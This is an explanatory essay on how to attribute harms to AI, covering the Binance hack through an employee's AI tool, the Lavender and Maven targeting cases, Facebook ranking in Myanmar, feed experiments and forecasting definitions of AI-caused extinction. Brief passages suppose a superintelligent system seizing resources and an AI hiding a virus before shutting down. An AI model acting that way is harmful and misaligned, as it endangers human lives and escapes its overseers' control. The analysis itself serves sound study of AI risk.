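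Greig cites the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, which counted about 40,000 laundering transactions through 12,000 wallets. Elliptic's co-founder thought people were supervising ordinary automation. The speed of the automated laundering made the money harder to freeze, so automation increased the final loss but did not affect whether the theft succeeded. By 3 November the industry had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

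That leaves the events of 20 October. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new thing about the attack was that the victim had AI. He says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Segal's company makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in how people see fake interviews, but Binance's timeline supports him on this point.

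### Would it have worked without the AI tool?

Nobody outside the investigation can say yet whether the AI tool got the hackers through a barrier they couldn't otherwise have passed or only saved them a few hours. They already controlled one engineer's computer, and both Constantin and Segal describe the tool as one part of how the hackers reached the other two.

The group's history suggests that it can carry out large thefts without such a tool. According to Greig, the FBI blames the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from another company in April 2026. Segal says that Binance is the first large case in which a victim's own AI tool appears in the public record. But the group's history is evidence of how often such thefts succeed, and much weaker evidence of whether this one would have succeeded without the tool.

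The probability of necessity also depends on the time frame. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hackers had an 80% chance of eventually reaching the wallets with the tool and 60% without it. If the tool could only help them, the probability of necessity is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%. If their chance of reaching the wallets by 29 October was 60% with the tool and 15% without it, the probability of necessity for a theft by that date is 75%. A delay might also have let Binance stop the theft, since it had caught the June infection and could have caught this one.

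Choosing a baseline is just as difficult. If Binance had never adopted the AI tool, it might have given an ordinary internal program the same access, and the hackers could have hijacked that. For a company deciding what to fix, an AI tool with narrower access is a more useful comparison. Other fixes would have stopped the attack earlier. Segal recommends running strangers' code on a disposable virtual machine, a sealed-off simulated computer, which he says "removes the entire attack". If he is right, the choice of machine for a coding test was also a but-for cause, and a much easier one to remove.

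Better evidence could settle some of this. The tool's logs would show what the hackers asked it to do and what it gave them. Access records would show whether the second engineer's own credentials already gave the same access. Signs of failed attempts before 20 October would suggest that the tool mattered more. Binance could also rebuild the network as it stood that morning, give a team of security testers the same infected computer without the AI tool, and see how far they got and how long it took. Several teams would be better than one, since a single result could be luck.

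Some of that evidence may no longer exist. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went. The published account is the company's own, and Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that it is preliminary and awaits independent review. A lawsuit might reveal more detail, but customers have little reason to sue. Binance has promised to cover their losses, and AFP's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reports that it had already replaced 98% of the affected assets from its own funds. Governments may have more reason to ask for the logs, if only to decide whether a loss this large meets a legal definition of an AI catastrophe.

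## AI target selection in war: the system, the policy and the commander

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine published *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. It describes software, also called Lavender, that the Israeli army was using in its war against Hamas in Gaza. According to Abraham, the software scored almost everybody in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it had marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, he reports, staff checked a few hundred of the names by hand and judged that 90% were right, and the army then approved the list for wide use.

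Longreads (2024), which published an extract, reports that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would not catch a man whom the software had wrongly marked as a militant. If the 90% accuracy figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants, though the army did not attack everyone on it. Fortune (2024) cautions that the sources were anonymous and their claims unverified.

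The army, or IDF, told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Such directives are compatible with Abraham's account, since officers can skip an examination they are required to make. But the army and Abraham disagree about whether the software predicted who was a militant. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

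Since then, the evidence about the army's rules has improved more than the evidence about its software. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed. Later, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described a military intelligence database of 47,653 suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army confirmed that the database exists. The 83% figure covers every kind of strike, so it can't show what Lavender added. But the database reportedly draws on the two groups' own documents, so comparing it with Lavender's 37,000 names would give a better estimate of Lavender's error rate, though nobody outside the army has both.

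### What a targeting system can change

A system like Lavender could affect which people an army attacks, how many strikes it can carry out, and how carefully anyone checks each one. Commanders separately decide how many civilian deaths to accept. Each of these needs its own baseline:

| What might have changed | Baseline | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | The same number of strikes, with targets chosen by human analysts | Error rates for the software and for analysts |
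| Number of strikes | Only as many strikes as analysts could prepare | Targets found per day with and without the software |
| Care in checking | The same list, with a full review of each name | Time spent on each review, and how many names it removed |
| Civilian deaths accepted | The same targets under a lower limit | Expected and actual deaths in each strike |

We can't tell whether Lavender, with an error rate of 10%, chose targets worse than Israeli analysts would have, because there is no published error rate for analysts doing the same job. The closest comparison is for Maven, an American targeting system. Air Force Times cites 2024 figures of about 60% accuracy for Maven and 84% for human analysts, but those figures are for recognizing objects in images, not deciding who belongs to an armed group. The Lieber Institute, a law of war center at West Point, says that if Lavender draws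 on facial recognition, it could also repeat that technology's mistakes.

AI probably has a larger effect on the number of strikes. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until 2023, said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system had found 100 in a day. He was referring to Habsora, which proposes buildings, rather than people, as targets. A former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation called it "a mass assassination factory".

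The number of names also affects how carefully people check them. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could approve them all in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take more than 18 years of full-time work. The army could have hired more reviewers or attacked fewer people, so the short check was still a choice, but the list would not have been that long without the software.

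### The limit on civilian deaths

SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that one of the Guardian's sources was authorized to kill 15 to 20 civilians when the target was a low-ranking militant. The source said the army used cheap bombs on these militants because "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". Abraham's sources said that the army preferred to attack militants at home, where their families were, because they were easier to find there. Software alerted officers when a target came home, but people chose which bombs to use, where to strike and how many civilian deaths to allow.

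The software and the limit can multiply each other's effects, as smoking and asbestos do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army can carry out 10 strikes a day with analysts alone and 40 with AI, and that a strike kills one civilian on average under a strict limit and five under a loose one. The number of civilians killed per day is then:

| | Strict limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts only | 10 | 50 |
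| With AI | 40 | 200 |

Removing the AI would prevent 150 of the 200 deaths (75%), and tightening the limit would prevent 160 (80%). The software adds 150 deaths a day under the loose limit but 30 under the strict one. It would therefore be wrong to blame only the software, or to blame neither the software nor the limit.

The software's role is hard to separate from people's decisions, because people also set its threshold. One of Abraham's sources said the number of names kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When officers broadened the definition, the system's output began to include police and civil defense workers. It would be unfair to call those names software errors, because the system was applying the definition people had given it.

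The army's records might still make it possible to separate the effect of Lavender from the effect of the limit on civilian deaths. One officer told the Guardian that the limit went up and down and was at one point as low as five. If Lavender stayed the same while the limit changed, comparing strikes just before and after each change would show how much the limit mattered. The comparison would have to account for the fighting, which also got heavier and lighter over the same weeks.

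### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike destroyed much of a primary school in the city of Minab. Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside it. According to Air Force Times, satellite images show that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016.

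There is fairly good evidence that outdated data played a role. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that old targeting data may have led to the mistake. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites public reports that an analyst had questioned the data as early as 2019. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the targeting staff missed an analyst's note because their computer systems were not connected. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports for CNN that senior commanders, in their rush to supply targets, bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date.

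The old record was probably a but-for cause of the strike. Military experts said the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The bypassed warnings were probably a but-for cause too.

AI's part is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its most important targets. But Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for the targeting of the school. They said it was part of a fixed site on a list the military had built over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets.

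EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a later account from Bloomberg, whose sources had taken part in the internal review. They said that military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended it among the sites for the first day, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than Albergotti's because its sources were closer to the investigation. In both accounts, though, the original error was in the data before any software used it.

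Whether Maven was a but-for cause depends on what it is compared with. Human planners with the same records would probably have approved the same building. But Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If the military had attacked only as many sites as planners could prepare by hand, it might have left this building out, or somebody might have had time to look at a recent photograph. Albergotti suggests a third comparison, in which the military used more AI. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the wall.

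The public record doesn't show which of these is closest to the truth. The most useful evidence would include Maven's log for the site, the warnings its users saw, and the time they spent on the site. The Pentagon should have all of this. Cohen reports that investigators submitted their findings in April and that Central Command, which ran the war, let only a handful of officers see the interviews. Cohen also reports that nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July, though an American official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review. The Pentagon had still published nothing by late October.

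Without those records, outsiders can establish only part of what happened, whereas regulators could at least see every trade after the flash crash. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its investigators used satellite images, videos and interviews, which can show that missiles hit a recognizable school but not what was on a planner's screen.

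Secrecy also distorts counts of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists the Minab strike as one in which a "purportedly" AI-enabled system was "reportedly" implicated. The wording is suitably cautious, but a simple count of the entries will include Minab as an AI incident and miss strikes where the military kept its use of AI secret.

### Causing a war and changing its toll

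The war in Gaza followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and would have happened without Lavender. The system may have affected how many people died, but attributing every death in Gaza to AI would be as wrong as attributing none.

A faster war does not always kill more people. Suppose a war would kill 100 civilians a day for 200 days without AI, and 250 a day for 100 days with it. On day 100, AI seems to have added 15,000 deaths. By day 200 the difference is only 5,000, because another 10,000 civilians would have died in the longer war without AI. An estimate of the deaths AI added can therefore be far too high if it is made during the war. An estimate made after a shortened war will also be too high if it ignores the deaths that the earlier ending prevented.

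AI could also make a war more likely, through fear of a nuclear first strike or by persuading leaders that they can win quickly. Suppose it raises the chance of the war above from 10% to 12%. Expected deaths then rise from 2,000 (10% of 20,000) to 3,000 (12% of 25,000), and the extra 1,000 have different sources:

| Source of the extra deaths | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The war is more likely | 2% × 20,000 | 400 |
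| The war is deadlier | 10% × 5,000 | 500 |
| Both together | 2% × 5,000 | 100 |

If the war breaks out, the chance that it would not have happened without AI is 1 − 10/12, or about 17%, assuming that AI never prevents such wars. In that case all 25,000 deaths are due to AI, and otherwise only 5,000 are. The expected number of deaths due to AI is therefore about 8,300, a third of the toll. This is an average over the two cases, so no historian could identify those 8,300 people among the dead. Forecasters face a cruder version of the same problem when they must classify such a war under AI, war, or both.

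### Who answers for a strike

Many lawyers and human rights groups think focusing on AI distracts from the responsibility of the people in charge. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the Minab findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the American military has a duty to take all feasible precautions whatever its officers intended. The legal site Lawfare also attributes the problem to the Defense Department rather than to the use of AI in targeting. It cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets. Armies were making such mistakes long before anyone could attribute them to a chatbot. A further, practical argument is that a commander who can blame the software has less reason to check its output.

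The opposing view is that blaming commanders one at a time hides what the system does. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon program that produced Maven, told Albergotti that there is a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". If each strike has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong building, an army should expect one such mistake in 100 strikes and ten in 1,000. Ten investigations might each correctly find that an officer should have looked more closely, but none would show that nine of the mistakes happened because the army carried out ten times as many strikes.

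These views are more compatible than they seem. Senior commanders, not software, decided to attack 1,000 sites in a day and to let officers approve a death in 20 seconds, and they could have known that more strikes and shorter checks would mean more mistakes. Measuring the system's effect would shift some of the blame from the officer who approved a particular target to the commanders who set the pace.

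## Social media ranking, Myanmar and political decline

A targeting system is only a few steps from the deaths it may cause, but a social media feed is much further away, because its posts can lead to deaths only through what readers go on to do. The best-known attempt to trace that path concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, Myanmar's army began what it called "clearance operations". A fact-finding mission reported to the UN Human Rights Council that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh within a year. It found that the operations had destroyed all or part of at least 392 villages, and it considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative.

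Facebook had about 18 million users in Myanmar, and most of them used the internet mainly through Facebook. Many posts described the Rohingya as invaders or animals. Facebook's ranking system, which predicts which posts people will react to and shows those first, helped determine who saw them. Such systems are an older kind of AI than chatbots and have had much longer to affect societies.

### Tool, amplifier or necessary condition

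In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role", as TIME reported. The mission's report that September was more cautious. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate, but called for an examination of how far posts had led to real violence.

Facebook commissioned a study from BSR, a consultancy that kept editorial control. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) found that posts had been linked to violence but that the relationship was "not fully understood". In a table of future risks, it rated Facebook as "directly linked" to incitement on the platform, rather than as causing or contributing to it. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argued that the study sidestepped the difficult questions the UN mission had raised.

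Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that the company, by then called Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the harm because its algorithms "proactively amplified" hatred. In one example, activists created stickers that users could put on hateful posts to promote peace. According to an activist involved, the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the post to more people.

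| Source | Wording | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission's report | "useful instrument" | A tool that others used, with an unknown effect on the violence |
| BSR | "directly linked" | Less than a contributing cause |
| Amnesty International | "substantially contributed" | An amplifier, and so a contributing cause |

Whether a company "contributed to" a harm or is only "linked to" it affects who pays. Under the UN's principles for business, a company that contributed should help to remedy the harm, while one that is only linked to it has weaker duties. Rohingya refugees had asked Meta for $1 million for education in the camps. Amnesty didn't need to show that the harm would not have happened without Facebook, because the guidelines it used also define contributing as making a harm easier or giving someone an incentive to cause it.

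A but-for claim would be hard to defend. Army operations in 1978 and the early 1990s each drove more than 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, long before Facebook existed. In 2017 the army began airlifting soldiers into the region weeks before the attacks it said it was responding to, and the UN mission concluded that the operations were planned.

Facebook may have mattered more for some parts of the violence than for others. Victoire Rio, who worked on technology and human rights in Myanmar, thought it was difficult to link the events of 2017 to individual posts. She pointed instead to the public's overwhelming support for the army, which followed years of Facebook campaigning by the army and Buddhist nationalists. That support could have made the operations politically easier, even if the generals would have ordered them without it. Local men also joined in some of the looting, burning and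 killing. Facebook might have made them more willing, although the UN mission found that the army had organized them.

An earlier riot in Mandalay is a stronger candidate for a but-for case. In July 2014 a Facebook post falsely blamed two Muslim men for a rape. Lethal violence followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked the site. Because the case involves one rumor in one city over a few days, an investigator could check how the rioters heard the story and whether it was already spreading elsewhere.

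How much harm to attribute to the ranking system also depends on the baseline. If Facebook had never come to Myanmar, the army would not have had its largest audience. With better moderation, Facebook would have removed more of the hatred, however it ranked posts. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, based in Dublin. Only a comparison with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts a user follows, isolates the effect of the ranking system. With that feed, the commander-in-chief's followers would still have seen his posts.

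### Experiments on feeds

Before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one for some consenting users. These users spent less time on Meta's platforms and saw more political posts, but the researchers found no significant change in polarization.

During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. The extension let them do this without the platform's cooperation. People who saw fewer of these posts felt slightly warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt slightly colder.

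A third team, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), tested both turning X's ranking on and turning it off. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed in the summer of 2023.

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | 3 months | Ranking off: no significant change in polarization |
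| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 10 days | Feelings toward the other party moved by just over 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks | Ranking on: political views moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Ranking off: no measurable change |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning on the ranking raised the share who called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable from 20% to 25%. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not measurably change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that these deeper identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment lasts.

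Gauthier and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that turning the ranking off had no effect because people kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. If so, an experiment that removes the ranking underestimates the effect it has already had. The participants in the Meta study had also used ranked feeds before the study began, so its null result doesn't show that those feeds never affected them.

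This explanation is uncertain because the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, the ranked feed. Adjusting for age, education and other measured differences didn't change the results, but these users may differ in ways nobody measured, such as how they react to new content.

### The control group lives in the same country

Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures the effect of one person's feed while everybody else's stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that hostility between parties in a country averages 40 out of 100 without ranked feeds and 50 with them. One point of the increase comes from what people see in their own feeds, and the other nine come from angrier politicians, newspapers and neighbors. An experiment that turns off one person's ranking would find a drop from 50 to 49, which is correct for that person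 but only a tenth of the effect on the country.

The error can also go the other way. If ranking wins voters for one party and its rivals respond with campaigns that win them back, an experiment will find an effect on individuals even though the election result stays the same.

There is some evidence that political parties adapt to ranking changes. In leaked Facebook documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021, one Polish party's social media team estimated that a 2018 ranking change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. A Pole with a chronological feed would still have seen a more negative campaign. In Myanmar, Facebook began paying publishers in 2016 through a feature called Instant Articles, and Amnesty International says this rewarded the most inflammatory stories. Reordering one reader's feed wouldn't have changed what publishers wrote.

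Piccardi's ten-day experiment also can't show how the effect changes over years. Participants moved about two points. At that rate they would cross the whole 100-point scale in under a year and a half, which is absurd, so the effect must slow down or fade. But a small effect that lasts could still add up over ten years.

To measure the effect on a society, researchers need whole communities that differ in exposure. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi, but hills kept its signal from reaching some villages. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with villages that could not. Amnesty International cites his early estimate that killings were 65–77% higher in villages with a signal, which would make the attributable fraction in those villages 39–44%.

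In the version he published in 2014, he attributed about 10% of the violence nationwide to the station. He also found that militia violence spread to neighboring villages, and that this spillover was larger than the direct effect of the broadcasts. Simply comparing villages with and without a signal would have missed much of the harm, because some of it happened in villages without one.

A similar study might be possible in Myanmar, where mobile internet reached some places before others. It could show whether more local men joined the attacks where more people used Facebook. It couldn't show whether Facebook influenced the army's decision to attack, because every village faced the same army.

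For AI in general, even this kind of comparison is disappearing. People in a village without chatbots still have a government that uses them, and they read news that chatbots helped write. Researchers studying AI's effect on politics may soon have no unexposed country to compare against.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could destroy a civilization in this diffuse way. Her "decisive" catastrophe is abrupt and has an identifiable source, such as a superintelligent system that seizes resources to pursue its goal. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until some event causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

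Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of earlier jobs, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Societies with more trust and healthier economies might have survived the same blackout.

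In the terms used for the flash crash, the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario is the trigger and the earlier damage is a background condition. AI is involved in both, which makes attribution look easier than it usually would be. If the trigger were a drought or an ordinary banking crisis, most people would probably call that the cause, and AI's contribution would be much harder to see.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment; together these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone; and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. He argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he sets aside AI's benefits because he is interested in the worst cases.

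The second claim has the same form as the interaction between smoking and asbestos, so the shares of the separate harms can again add up to more than 100%. Bales warns in a footnote against double counting. If AI is behind all the harms, this overlap doesn't affect whether AI caused the catastrophe, since removing AI would prevent them all, but it matters a great deal if one company's products spread the disinformation and another's replaced the workers.

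He also chooses not to require that the interactions were necessary for the catastrophe. A disaster could therefore fit his model even if one of the harms would have been enough to cause it alone. That standard is reasonable for warning about possible catastrophes, but too loose for determining what caused one after it has happened.

Critics of the accumulative view can object that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that monitoring could detect when institutions approach a breaking point, though she leaves open which signals would give early warning. Her reply works better as an argument for monitoring than as an answer about causes, because a falling measure of trust would show that a country was becoming fragile but not what was making it so.

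The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulating AI risk to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually reduce their reserves and nothing seems wrong until a shock arrives. No single decision to use AI appears to make a difference, so a regulator who judges each decision separately may approve them all. She suggests developing something like central banks' stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a given shock.

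A stress test could also provide evidence about causes if someone ran it twice. A hospital could rehearse a blackout once with its AI systems and once with the procedures they replaced, then compare how many patients it could treat each time. The same method would work for a power grid but not for an election, because nobody can recreate the trust that voters had in 2010.

### Decline caused by AI, or decline with AI present

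Climate scientists also had only one planet and no untouched control. One way they identified the cause of its warming was to look for a pattern that other causes would not produce. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Claims about AI and politics need predictions that are just as specific, preferably written down before anyone sees the data:

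| What to look for | It suggests AI drove the decline if... | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Decline starts after adoption, and starts later where adoption was later | Late adopters differ in other ways and feel effects from abroad |
| Who is affected | It is worst among the people or institutions most exposed | Effects spread to people who are less exposed |
| Changes to a system | Behavior shifts soon after a company changes its algorithm | Other events happen at the same time, and some effects don't reverse |
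| Trials by region | Regions with the system on and off grow apart | Only the company or a government can run them |

The evidence on the second row is awkward for anyone who blames social media for American polarization. In 2017 the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reported that polarization had risen fastest among the oldest Americans, who used the internet and social media least. That counts against the idea that people's own feeds caused most of the increase, but it is weaker evidence against effects that reach older people through television and politicians. If indirect effects can explain every result, though, the claim that social media drove the decline can't be tested, so its supporters should say in advance how large those effects are and where they should appear.

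The same applies to a fall in trust in courts or elections. If it began ten years before a country adopted AI and continued at the same speed afterward, AI was probably just present. If it sped up in one region after another as each adopted AI, that would be much better evidence, especially if the order of adoption depended on something unrelated to politics, such as where a company happened to build its network first. (Forecasting questions on institutional decline face the same difficulty if they ask whether AI was responsible.)

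Companies could run better tests than outsiders can. Meta has emergency settings that reduce how strongly its algorithms amplify posts, and according to Amnesty International it used them around the 2020 American election and the Capitol riot of January 2021. If Meta turned on such settings in randomly chosen regions at different times, researchers could compare whole communities, including their newspapers and politicians. But if a region did not recover, the algorithms might still have caused damage that persists after the settings change. Introducing a new system region by region would avoid this problem, but only if researchers started measuring before the first region got it.

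## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: AI extinction under a one-year but-for rule

Forecasters have to decide what would count as an AI-caused catastrophe before anything has happened, while researchers who study feeds can look at the data before deciding what AI did. Forecasters write their definition into resolution criteria, the rules for resolving a question as yes or no.

The Forecasting Research Institute had to write such rules for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters worked in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written arguments.

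One question in the tournament was about human extinction due to AI, where extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. AI counted as responsible if it was the "direct or proximate cause". That included events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the year before. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) restate this rule, which they later reused, in *Conditional Trees*.

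Each phrase excludes some events or leaves them in doubt:

| Phrase | Borderline event | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people | AI-controlled weapons kill everyone except 10,000 people in remote tribes | No |
| Direct or proximate cause | An AI system fires nuclear missiles minutes before human generals would have fired them | Probably, although the AI was not a but-for cause |
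| Extremely unlikely | A cult releases a deadly virus. Its chance of success was 50% with AI and would have been 5% without | Unclear, because the rule gives no number |
| Substantial involvement | Attackers use a chatbot only to translate a laboratory manual that they could not otherwise read | Unclear, because the help was necessary but small |
| Within one year | Attackers design a virus with AI and release it two years later | No, unless AI also played a substantial part in the final year |

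Courts use "proximate" to exclude but-for causes such as the trucker's speed in the Texas collision, whereas the tournament used it to include but-for causes that came within a year. If someone deliberately released a virus that AI had helped to make, a court might hold that the decision to release it broke the chain of causation. Under the tournament's rule, the resulting extinction would still count as due to AI.

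The missile example is a case of over-determination. The AI that fired the missiles would be the direct cause of the deaths, even though everyone would have died that morning anyway. McCaslin and colleagues write that the definition "encompasses" but-for events, which suggests that a but-for cause was enough but not always required.

"Extremely unlikely" is hard to interpret because it describes only p0, the probability without AI. Suppose AI raises the chance of extinction this century from 10 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. Extinction would still have been extremely unlikely without AI, so on a literal reading it counts as an AI extinction, even though the chance that AI was necessary for it is only 1 − 10/11, or 9%. The organizers almost certainly meant to ask how likely the cult, with the laboratory and plans it had a year earlier, was to succeed without AI. But forecasters had to supply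 that starting point themselves.

Whether AI's involvement falls within the one-year limit also depends on what counts as "the event." Suppose attackers use AI to design a virus in January 2040 and release it in November, and the population falls below 5,000 in 2042. AI's involvement is within the limit if the event is the release, but not if it is the fall below 5,000.

The time limit excludes remote causes. Without it, an AI tool that helped somebody pass a biology exam decades earlier could be a but-for cause of the extinction. But it also excludes some clear cases. Under this rule, an AI system that hid a virus somewhere and then shut down 13 months before the virus escaped would not count as having caused the extinction.

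The limit will also exclude fewer catastrophes as AI becomes a background condition. Once removing even a single year of AI would change almost everything, excluding catastrophes in which AI was merely present will depend almost entirely on the word "substantial."

### Opinion in 2022

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the tournament's median expert put the chance of extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe due to AI that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Both groups last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these numbers are a poor guide to what the same people would think now.

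The low figures for extinction partly reflect the threshold of 5,000 people. Several teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down everyone on remote islands or in the jungle. One team estimated that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes, twice the threshold.

Details of a survey question that have nothing to do with causation can affect the answers even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples of probabilities. A gap between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that their definitions of "caused by AI" explain it.

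After the tournament, the organizers also asked how likely human extinction was by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, a question that needed no causal rule. They defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or change the economy as much. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1%, compared with 0.225% from the same group for extinction due to AI. For the experts, the figures were 6% and 2%.

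Nobody has to decide what "due to" means to answer the second question. But the 1% includes extinction by asteroid, and to work out what AI adds one would also need a forecast for a world where general AI doesn't arrive. (Researchers have since asked for both forecasts about epidemics.)

### A war that an unbuilt AI would have prevented

A year before the tournament, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers using a much wider definition. They counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included catastrophes that AI caused directly and those that would not have happened without AI. It also included a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it permanently falls far short of what it could have achieved.

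A reader pointed out that an existential catastrophe could count as "due to AI" even if no AI was involved. Suppose nobody has built general AI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year destroys civilization. The war would count if a well-designed AI would have prevented it. The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that the instructions should have made this clearer. They guessed that most participants hadn't thought of such cases and that the ambiguity hadn't distorted the results much. One respondent, however, remembered being unsure whether to include them.

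Another reader objected that the definition covered catastrophes from too much AI as well as from too little, so a high probability wouldn't show whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The team answered that humanity could avoid both kinds of catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, and that the survey was about what might go wrong, not what to do.

That defense is fair for a survey meant to compare scenarios, but the rule is far too broad as a definition of cause. The more a future AI could do, the more catastrophes it could have prevented. Eventually even an asteroid strike would count as "due to AI" because nobody built the AI that would have deflected it. AI's share of existential risk would approach 100% even if AI harmed no one, much as all breast cancer can be attributed to "being over 15".

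The two definitions differ mostly in their baseline. The tournament's forecasters compared the actual world with one where AI had not been substantially involved for the past year. Respondents to the 2021 survey had to compare it with any world where people had made better decisions about AI. The nuclear war and the virus released two years after its design are due to AI only under the second definition.

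### Wider harms and a longer period

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up to the tournament in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much about AI risk. They recruited 11 "skeptical" forecasters, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. The two groups read, debated and held video calls for eight weeks. Because the researchers picked people with opposing views, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far experts in general disagree.

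The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The researchers also asked about a broader set of harms resulting from people misusing AI or from AI itself going wrong, which included extinction, a fall in the population by half, and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

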